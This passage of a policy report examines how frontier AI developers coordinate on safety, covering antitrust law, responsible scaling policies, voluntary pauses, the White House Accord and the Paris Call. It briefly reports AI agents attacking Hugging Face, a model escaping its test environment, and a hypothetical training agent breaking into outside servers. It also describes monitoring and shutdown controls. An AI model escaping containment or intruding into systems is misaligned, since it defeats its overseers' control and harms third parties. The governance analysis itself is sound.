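| Who makes the rule? | Each developer decides for itself | The developers together | The developers, using one auditor's tests | A legislature or regulator |
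| What makes it binding? | Only public pressure | A contract | Contracts that involve the auditor | Law |
| Who checks? | The developer, or evaluators it invites | Whoever the contract names | The auditor | A regulator, or evaluators it accepts |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism | Damages or exclusion, if the contract allows | A report by the auditor and any agreed penalty | Legal penalties |
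| Who is inside? | Any developer that chooses to pause | Those that sign | The auditor's clients that agree to pause | All developers the law covers |
| Pattern | Mostly competitive | Cooperative | Cooperative | Hierarchical |

Voluntary pausing is the hardest version to classify. If developers pause separately because the public or their rivals expect it, they have no shared rule, so the arrangement is competitive even though it leads them to act cautiously. It becomes loosely cooperative if they publicly adopt the same tests and promise to respond to one another's failures.

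Coordination could make developers more willing to test thoroughly. Suppose there are five developers, and each has a 20% chance of finding a dangerous capability if it tests thoroughly. Pausing alone costs a developer 100, mainly because customers move to rivals, while pausing together costs each one 30. If only the developer that finds a dangerous capability has to pause, testing thoroughly adds an expected cost of 20. If all five have to pause, it adds only about 2.5, because a shared pause costs less and the other four developers' tests may trigger one anyway.

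Joining the scheme would still have an expected cost of about 20 for each developer, because there is a 67% chance, if the results are independent, that at least one of the five fails and everyone pauses. A company that could stay out would keep working, and might win customers, while the others waited. This is the free-rider problem again, and only the legal version of the scheme can bind a company that refuses to join. Even a law would not cover developers abroad unless it applied to the models they sold in the country.

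The scheme also needs an agreed line between an acceptable test result and a dangerous one. Groups in the climate experiments did much better when they knew where the threshold was, so a common test might help developers act together. But those players lost money automatically if they missed the threshold, whereas a developer that fails a test can carry on unless someone enforces the pause. A dangerous model may also pass a badly chosen test. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising, but name practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

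### Which agreements does competition law allow?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements among rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide customers without considering their benefits. For most other agreements, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

A safety motive does not by itself make an agreement between competitors legal under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that companies and professions can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

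Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates technical information from commercially sensitive matters such as prices, costs, output and strategic plans. On that basis, and from general antitrust principles, the likely risks are as follows:

| Agreement | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share jailbreaks and signs of an attack | Low | The information is technical and helps companies defend themselves |
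| Develop common tests that any company may use | Fairly low | Developers still decide what to release |
| Tell rivals about unreleased capabilities or launch plans | Higher | Rivals could use this to compete less |
| Refuse to deal with companies that lack a certificate | High | Members could shut out competitors |
| Delay releases or limit the pace of development | High and unsettled | Customers may get fewer or later products |

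In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That description fits most of what the Frontier Model Forum does. Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies can legally agree on the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. It also advises companies to keep making their own decisions, which an agreement to pause would prevent. If a developer remained free to ignore a warning, the arrangement would be voluntary again. Using a common auditor wouldn't remove the antitrust risk, because rivals can form an illegal agreement through a third party.

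Courts may soon have to consider whether AI developers can legally agree with each other to slow development. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four named plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

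The plaintiffs have to prove that the developers made an agreement. They point to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the heads of the other three developers publicly supported it. Similar statements on the same day are suggestive, but courts usually want more evidence than parallel conduct. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development. That is probably weaker evidence, because American law generally protects rivals that lobby the government together. Private messages about release dates, if any exist, would be much more damaging.

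Amodei had expected legal difficulty, and wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers but should give them a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The two positions may be compatible. Altman was talking about starting work that would give the public confidence in AI safety, and much of that work could consist of common tests. He did not claim that rivals could lawfully agree on how fast to develop their models.

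Current American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that regulation combined with one "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Two former enforcement chiefs, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also saw no need for special treatment. Kanter argued that the law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety, but neither he nor the others approved a joint slowdown.

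Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on the security information that companies may share. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already describe a plan to the department and learn whether it intends to challenge the plan. But customers can still sue even if an agency promises not to, so a Justice Department waiver would not have blocked the September case. Companies would also remain subject to European competition law under any US waiver.

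A 2004 law could give the Standards Authority some protection from antitrust suits. A standards body that notifies the authorities can limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, but the law doesn't cover the companies that take part. Direct public supervision can offer stronger protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that customers could not use antitrust law against fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee them. The AI companies lost a possible route to similar protection when their plan for federal oversight stalled, although an executive order alone might not have provided it.

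### Do joint safety rules protect incumbents?

Competitors also suspect that the large developers want safety rules for commercial reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He supports guardrails but objects to dominant companies setting them. Gomez has his own interest here, since the same rules could raise Cohere's costs. Ferguson's remark about moats shows that the suspicion extends beyond rival companies.

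Much of the evidence concerns timing. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Customers can run open-weight models on their own computers, often for less than a subscription would cost. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers called for slower progress just as cheaper Chinese open models were taking business from them. OpenAI and Anthropic had also warned American policymakers about those models in July.

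This shows the companies had a motive, but not that safety was a pretext. The Hugging Face break-in happened the same summer, so a developer that sincerely feared an accident might also have spoken out then. Loke herself thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial worries. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who warns of a "safety cartel", also believes many of their safety concerns are genuine.

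Even well-meant rules can protect incumbents. Suppose every developer has to pay $20 million a year for testing. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 10% for one with sales of $200 million. The plan for the Standards Authority has similar risks. According to 李, some in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that developers of open models will have little say in its standards.

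Companies have used safety standards to exclude rivals before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited new members to the private association that wrote the code and packed its annual meeting, which narrowly voted against the plastic conduit. Its maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the steel makers' campaign as protected lobbying. The association had no formal power to make law, but many state and local governments routinely adopted its code. A standard from the planned AI body could exclude rivals in the same way if governments or insurers relied on it.

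The developers mainly answer that the danger is real and needs common rules. Altman, for example, has called for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Their record is also some evidence against the charge. The three companies behind the Standards Authority first sought federal oversight, which would have limited their control over the rules. The Authority's first round of assessments would probably not cover most open-model developers, so the initial costs would fall mainly on the founders. Opponents of tighter oversight have interests too. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that developers need for faster progress.

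None of this fully answers Gomez's charge, because a company outside the first assessments may still have to meet the standards later. The authority itself would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. To refute the charge, the founders could give smaller developers and independent members votes on those benchmarks, publish the evidence behind them and scale fees to revenue.

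## What do developers do when they have no agreement with their rivals?

A developer that has no agreement with its rivals can still set rules for itself, stop training a model or hold back a release. It may do so out of caution or in the hope that its rivals will follow. Because it has signed no contract, it can later reverse these decisions.

### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published account of which model capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards it will apply once a model has them. OpenAI grades such capabilities as High or Critical, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha finds that these policies have clear triggers and name the people who decide, but handle each danger separately and have no explicit plan, for instance, for a cyberattack that disrupts a biology laboratory's safety procedures.

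Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. The other thresholds cover help with new kinds of weapon, models with enough access to carry out serious sabotage, and AI that automates research.

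The research threshold has been hard to define. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts a doubling in the rate of AI progress if automation is a plausible cause. In July it clarified that progress no faster than before does not count, even if research would have been much slower without AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Even a full doubling of that kind would count only if progress were also faster than in earlier years.

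At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. An outside reviewer must examine the company's risk report if the Trust asks, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but cannot stop the model.

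The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic can publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Some revisions added checks, such as the Trust's power to approve outside reviewers, but the company still writes the policy, does most of the checking and decides what happens after a breach.

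### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain a stronger promise. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it set out the safeguards required at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outran the company's safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation.

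Anthropic argues in the policy that the public's safety depends on what all developers do, so a pause by only one of them could make things worse. In that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

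This argument is plausible if a careful developer that pauses would lose customers and staff while its rivals lost nothing. It is weaker if a pause would ease the pressure on its rivals by leaving them one fewer competitor to keep up with. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise in advance, so nobody learned whether rivals would have paused too.

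Critics mainly worried about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider developers' safety promises worthless. In Anthropic's defence, Mengesha notes that the company had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. But Anthropic's own changelog describes its 2024 policy as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which outsiders had good reason to take as a firm promise.

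Anthropic can still choose to pause. In April 2026 it added a statement that it might do so even when none of its remaining commitments required it.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

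Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on a ten-point scale and a rival's score 3. OpenAI could lower its own to just above 3. The rival could not then use an identical clause to go lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's. Requiring a developer to stay more protective than its rival prevents the two from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still lets developers lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

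Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a looser reservation, that one company's security measures achieve much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. Under Meta's framework of the same year, a model poses a critical risk only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so Meta could argue that a model no longer qualifies once a rival's model can enable the same outcome.

Anthropic's current policy includes commitments for three situations. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed the research threshold.

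| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with highly capable models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it catches up |
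| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first commitment resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. The second could create a race to the top among careful developers, but it lapses if even one rival is careless. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises this problem with an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, which it says "never has to be kept".

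None of the three commitments covers a close race in which one developer has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic could then go ahead, but if it justified doing so by pointing to the risks its rivals were already creating, it would have to compare its safeguards with theirs and report what it had done to encourage regulation.

Such clauses describe a developer's reaction only in broad terms, so rivals must guess the details. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for specified emergencies. A developer might state, for example, which test result would make it suspend a model and what resources it would commit to the response. It could also post a bond that it would forfeit if it failed to act. The registry would help most when developers are willing to be careful but unsure whether their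 rivals are. A developer that benefited from secrecy would have little reason to file an honest plan.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that there is not yet any way to slow down together.

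The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. They signed as individuals, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything. They disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted developers to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

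Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow improvements in capability so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which he called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how powerful AI might go wrong. With current models, he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

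1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. The second needs an agreement among rivals, which competition law may forbid, and the third needs governments. Amodei put evaluators first because they would let outsiders verify promises about pace. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

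Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that frontier development needs to be paced, and promised that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of access. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's essay, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

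### How much access do the evaluators have?

Anthropic announced its first embedded team, from the outside evaluator METR, on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

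Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

Both companies had also sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more flexible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both pledges but thinks the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Developers that make the same public promise can still differ in what they let evaluators see and publish, so their contracts with evaluators would be more informative than their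 announcements.

### Pauses by single companies

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice between July and September 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August.

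In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It set no date for resuming, and the Associated Press reported that the company would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an essay of 30 November that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

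Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It disclosed the delay on 26 October in a filing for its stock market listing, and Amodei gave the details on 30 November. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security work fell short. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

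Anthropic continued to launch products despite the delay. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. Anthropic later paused the general release of new frontier models, reportedly until it could detect misuse better. Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't verify the training delay, because Anthropic alone knew the original start date and will decide when training begins. The filing is some evidence that the delay was real, since a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors. METR's staff may be able to check more directly.

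Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it may use the model for safety research but not for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach critical capabilities. Six waits would total 12 weeks at 14 days each, or 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models during the waits.

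It is doubtful that one company's pause caused another's. Anthropic's delay followed OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary attempt to meet a higher standard, not as a response to OpenAI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If so, Google did not pause its releases then, although it may have slowed work that outsiders cannot see.

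### Race to the top or race to the bottom?

Amodei has long argued that one careful company can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can copy published safety methods, and that detailed risk reports help the public demand more from all developers. Companies also compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the employers they rejected which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those employers then almost always take more interest in that practice.

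OpenAI's pledge on evaluators is the clearest recent example, since it came soon after Anthropic's and copied the practice, although no contract required it. The recruitment story is weaker evidence because it relies on Amodei's account, and "more interest" may not lead to a change in practice. Thezvi adds that recruits may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

The opposing argument is that competition makes each company cut back on safety to keep up. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports this, since the company cited competition as a reason. Anthropic also warned investors in its listing documents that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its September pause is further evidence of competitive pressure, but OpenAI still paused, so that pressure did not make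 caution impossible.

So far, developers have matched one another more clearly in giving evaluators access than in slowing down. Access takes staff time and may expose secrets, but it doesn't require a company to fall behind its rivals. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

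Amodei acknowledges a drawback to the race to the top: Anthropic has more influence over its rivals if it leads, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and considers even the best current practices inadequate. Higher safety standards would not be enough if the danger grew faster than the standards improved.

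### Is a matched pledge an agreement?

Companies can sometimes coordinate without an agreement. Two petrol stations facing each other across a road may both keep their prices high because each knows the other would match a cut within hours. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it depends on each side being able to see and respond to what the other does. A matched safety pledge would work similarly if Anthropic gave evaluators access because it expected OpenAI to stop giving them access otherwise.

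On the public record, the pledges fit the competitive pattern. Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI responded and did not make it conditional on a response. OpenAI called the access a good idea and copied it. But the two companies were discussing a standards body at the time, so private talks may have influenced what they said in public.

| | Anthropic's safety policy | The two evaluator pledges | Anthropic's training delay |
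|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | Anthropic | Each company for itself | Anthropic |
| What makes it binding? | Mainly its reputation | Reputation, and any contract with the evaluator | Mainly its reputation |
| Who checks? | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside review | Evaluators, within the limits of their access | Anthropic, and possibly METR |
| What follows a breach? | Internal correction and outside criticism | Criticism, including from the evaluator | Criticism, if anyone finds out |
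| Who is inside? | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic |

Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' protection if all of them have strong safeguards is closer to a tacit agreement. If every frontier developer published the same promise and could check the others' safeguards, each would have a reason to stay careful even without a signed agreement. The promise would work best in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would also need to expect lasting retaliation for cheating.

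A matched slowdown would be harder to sustain than matched access, because a few weeks of secret training could be valuable. Evaluators with good access to several developers might detect this, but they could warn rivals only if their contracts allowed it. OpenAI has also promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as a basis for shared capability thresholds. Developers could use published scores to notice when a competitor speeds up, but they could also see how far behind they are and have a reason to race.

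## What do voluntary commitments to governments commit developers to?

Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges about evaluators to the public, but developers have also made promises to governments, which can respond to a broken promise by passing a law. Most of these promises concern procedures, such as testing a model, hiring an auditor or building a way to shut a system down. Few limit what a developer may build or release, and none includes a penalty for breaking it.

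### From Washington to New Delhi

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven companies to make the same set of promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, to share information about risks and to develop ways of marking AI-generated material. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the administration said it was preparing an executive order and seeking legislation. It issued the order in October, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

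In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. This was a much stronger promise than the promise to test, because it limited what a company could build. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its promise to pause is in tension with what it signed in Seoul.

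Later summits asked companies for less. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson complained that the statement from the February 2025 Paris summit offered hazy goals such as "trustworthy" AI. She wrote that earlier summits had obtained specific promises from large companies to test their systems with government institutes. Sixty countries signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

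At the India summit in February 2026, governments issued a declaration stressing "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk considers close to the Trump administration's position. Companies there promised to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. Such tests might reveal, for example, that a safeguard works in English but fails in Hindi. Neither promise covers what a developer should do after finding a dangerous capability.

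### The White House Accord

After the incidents of summer 2026, these commitments focused on dangerous capabilities again. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

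Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of control:

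1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the monitoring works.
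4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent in training gets onto the internet and tries to break into another company's server. The monitoring should catch the attempt. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, the auditor should test the repair, and the board committee should make sure managers have funded it. None of the four layers requires the company to stop training, tell the government or publish the auditor's findings.

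The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The Accord says that they are committed to its steps whether or not these become law, and that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so a company that ignored the Accord would have little reason to expect a law in response.

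Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* compares the Accord with the agreements that the US government negotiates with companies over foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The author, who used to work on them, notes that the Accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, and use "will" only about holding meetings. This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the Accord ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this". But a company could argue that almost any amount of monitoring satisfies that commitment. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance.

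### The deadlines

The Accord had no dates. Officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026, and the White House then announced several dates. CNA reports part of the announcement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the passage on technical controls.

| Date | Step | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
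| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "Will aim" |

These dates make the Accord more precise, since each company either will or won't have hired an auditor by New Year's Day. The commitment on technical controls is looser, because a company can meet the December deadline by announcing a timetable that runs for years. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work without agreed criteria for judging the company.

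The board committee's review is only an aim, although it is the step that would get bad news to people who can overrule the managers. The White House statement also leaves open whether the six companies will share minimum standards or each write their own.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron chaired a video meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026. That evening the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which both governments and companies made promises. It contains three main commitments.

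One commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public repository for material such as test protocols. A country without its own testing institute could then compare two models without repeating the tests.

Another commitment is to hold everyone in the industry responsible according to their role. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them room to refuse. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in another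 country.

The remaining commitment covers warnings. Governments, researchers and developers promised to share information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. They were less certain about a permanent body for this work, and agreed only that it was worth exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

A developer keeps the shutdown promise by building a shutdown mechanism, even if it never uses the mechanism. The promise applies only to models the developer controls. Mistral AI, which signed, publishes open-weight models and can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The developers acknowledged the danger of users removing the safeguards from such models but did not promise a specific remedy.

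### Who signed in Paris?

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies.

| | Governments and international bodies | Companies and research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or gave support | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia; research groups including LawZero |
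| Took part without signing | Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom, the United States, the UN, the OECD | |
| Other notable absences from the signatories | China | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives a different list of signatories, which includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but not Sakana AI. Its list of governments is probably wrong. El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary said Japan had decided not to sign because nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage. The UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions the prime minister's part in the call but no signature. The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight others whose leaders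 took part, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*, so someone may have copied the list of participants.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. According to dpa-AFX, there was no official EU representative on the list, although three of the six governments that signed belong to the EU. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. The Call remains open to others. BetaKit questions how much it can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

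### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French AI safety group CeSIA thinks it does, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that there are also no sanctions, compulsory deadlines or international authority that could order a developer to suspend a model. Developers therefore keep control of the checks in practice, and can cite trade secrets when evaluators ask for deeper access. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency gave no timetable.

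The Call's firmest promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires nothing of developers where no such standard exists.

Penalties matter more for some parts of the Call than for others. A shared format for test results is a common standard, which needs little enforcement, but shutting down a valuable model while rivals carry on is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The Call is therefore more likely to improve information sharing than to make a developer shut down a model.

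### Testing agreements with government institutes

Under a testing agreement, a developer gives government specialists access to a model to look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

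The two institutes had early access to an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to OpenAI's o1, but they published their joint results only after customers could use the models. The Claude results appeared four weeks after the upgrade launched in October 2024, and the o1 results appeared about two weeks after that model launched in December.

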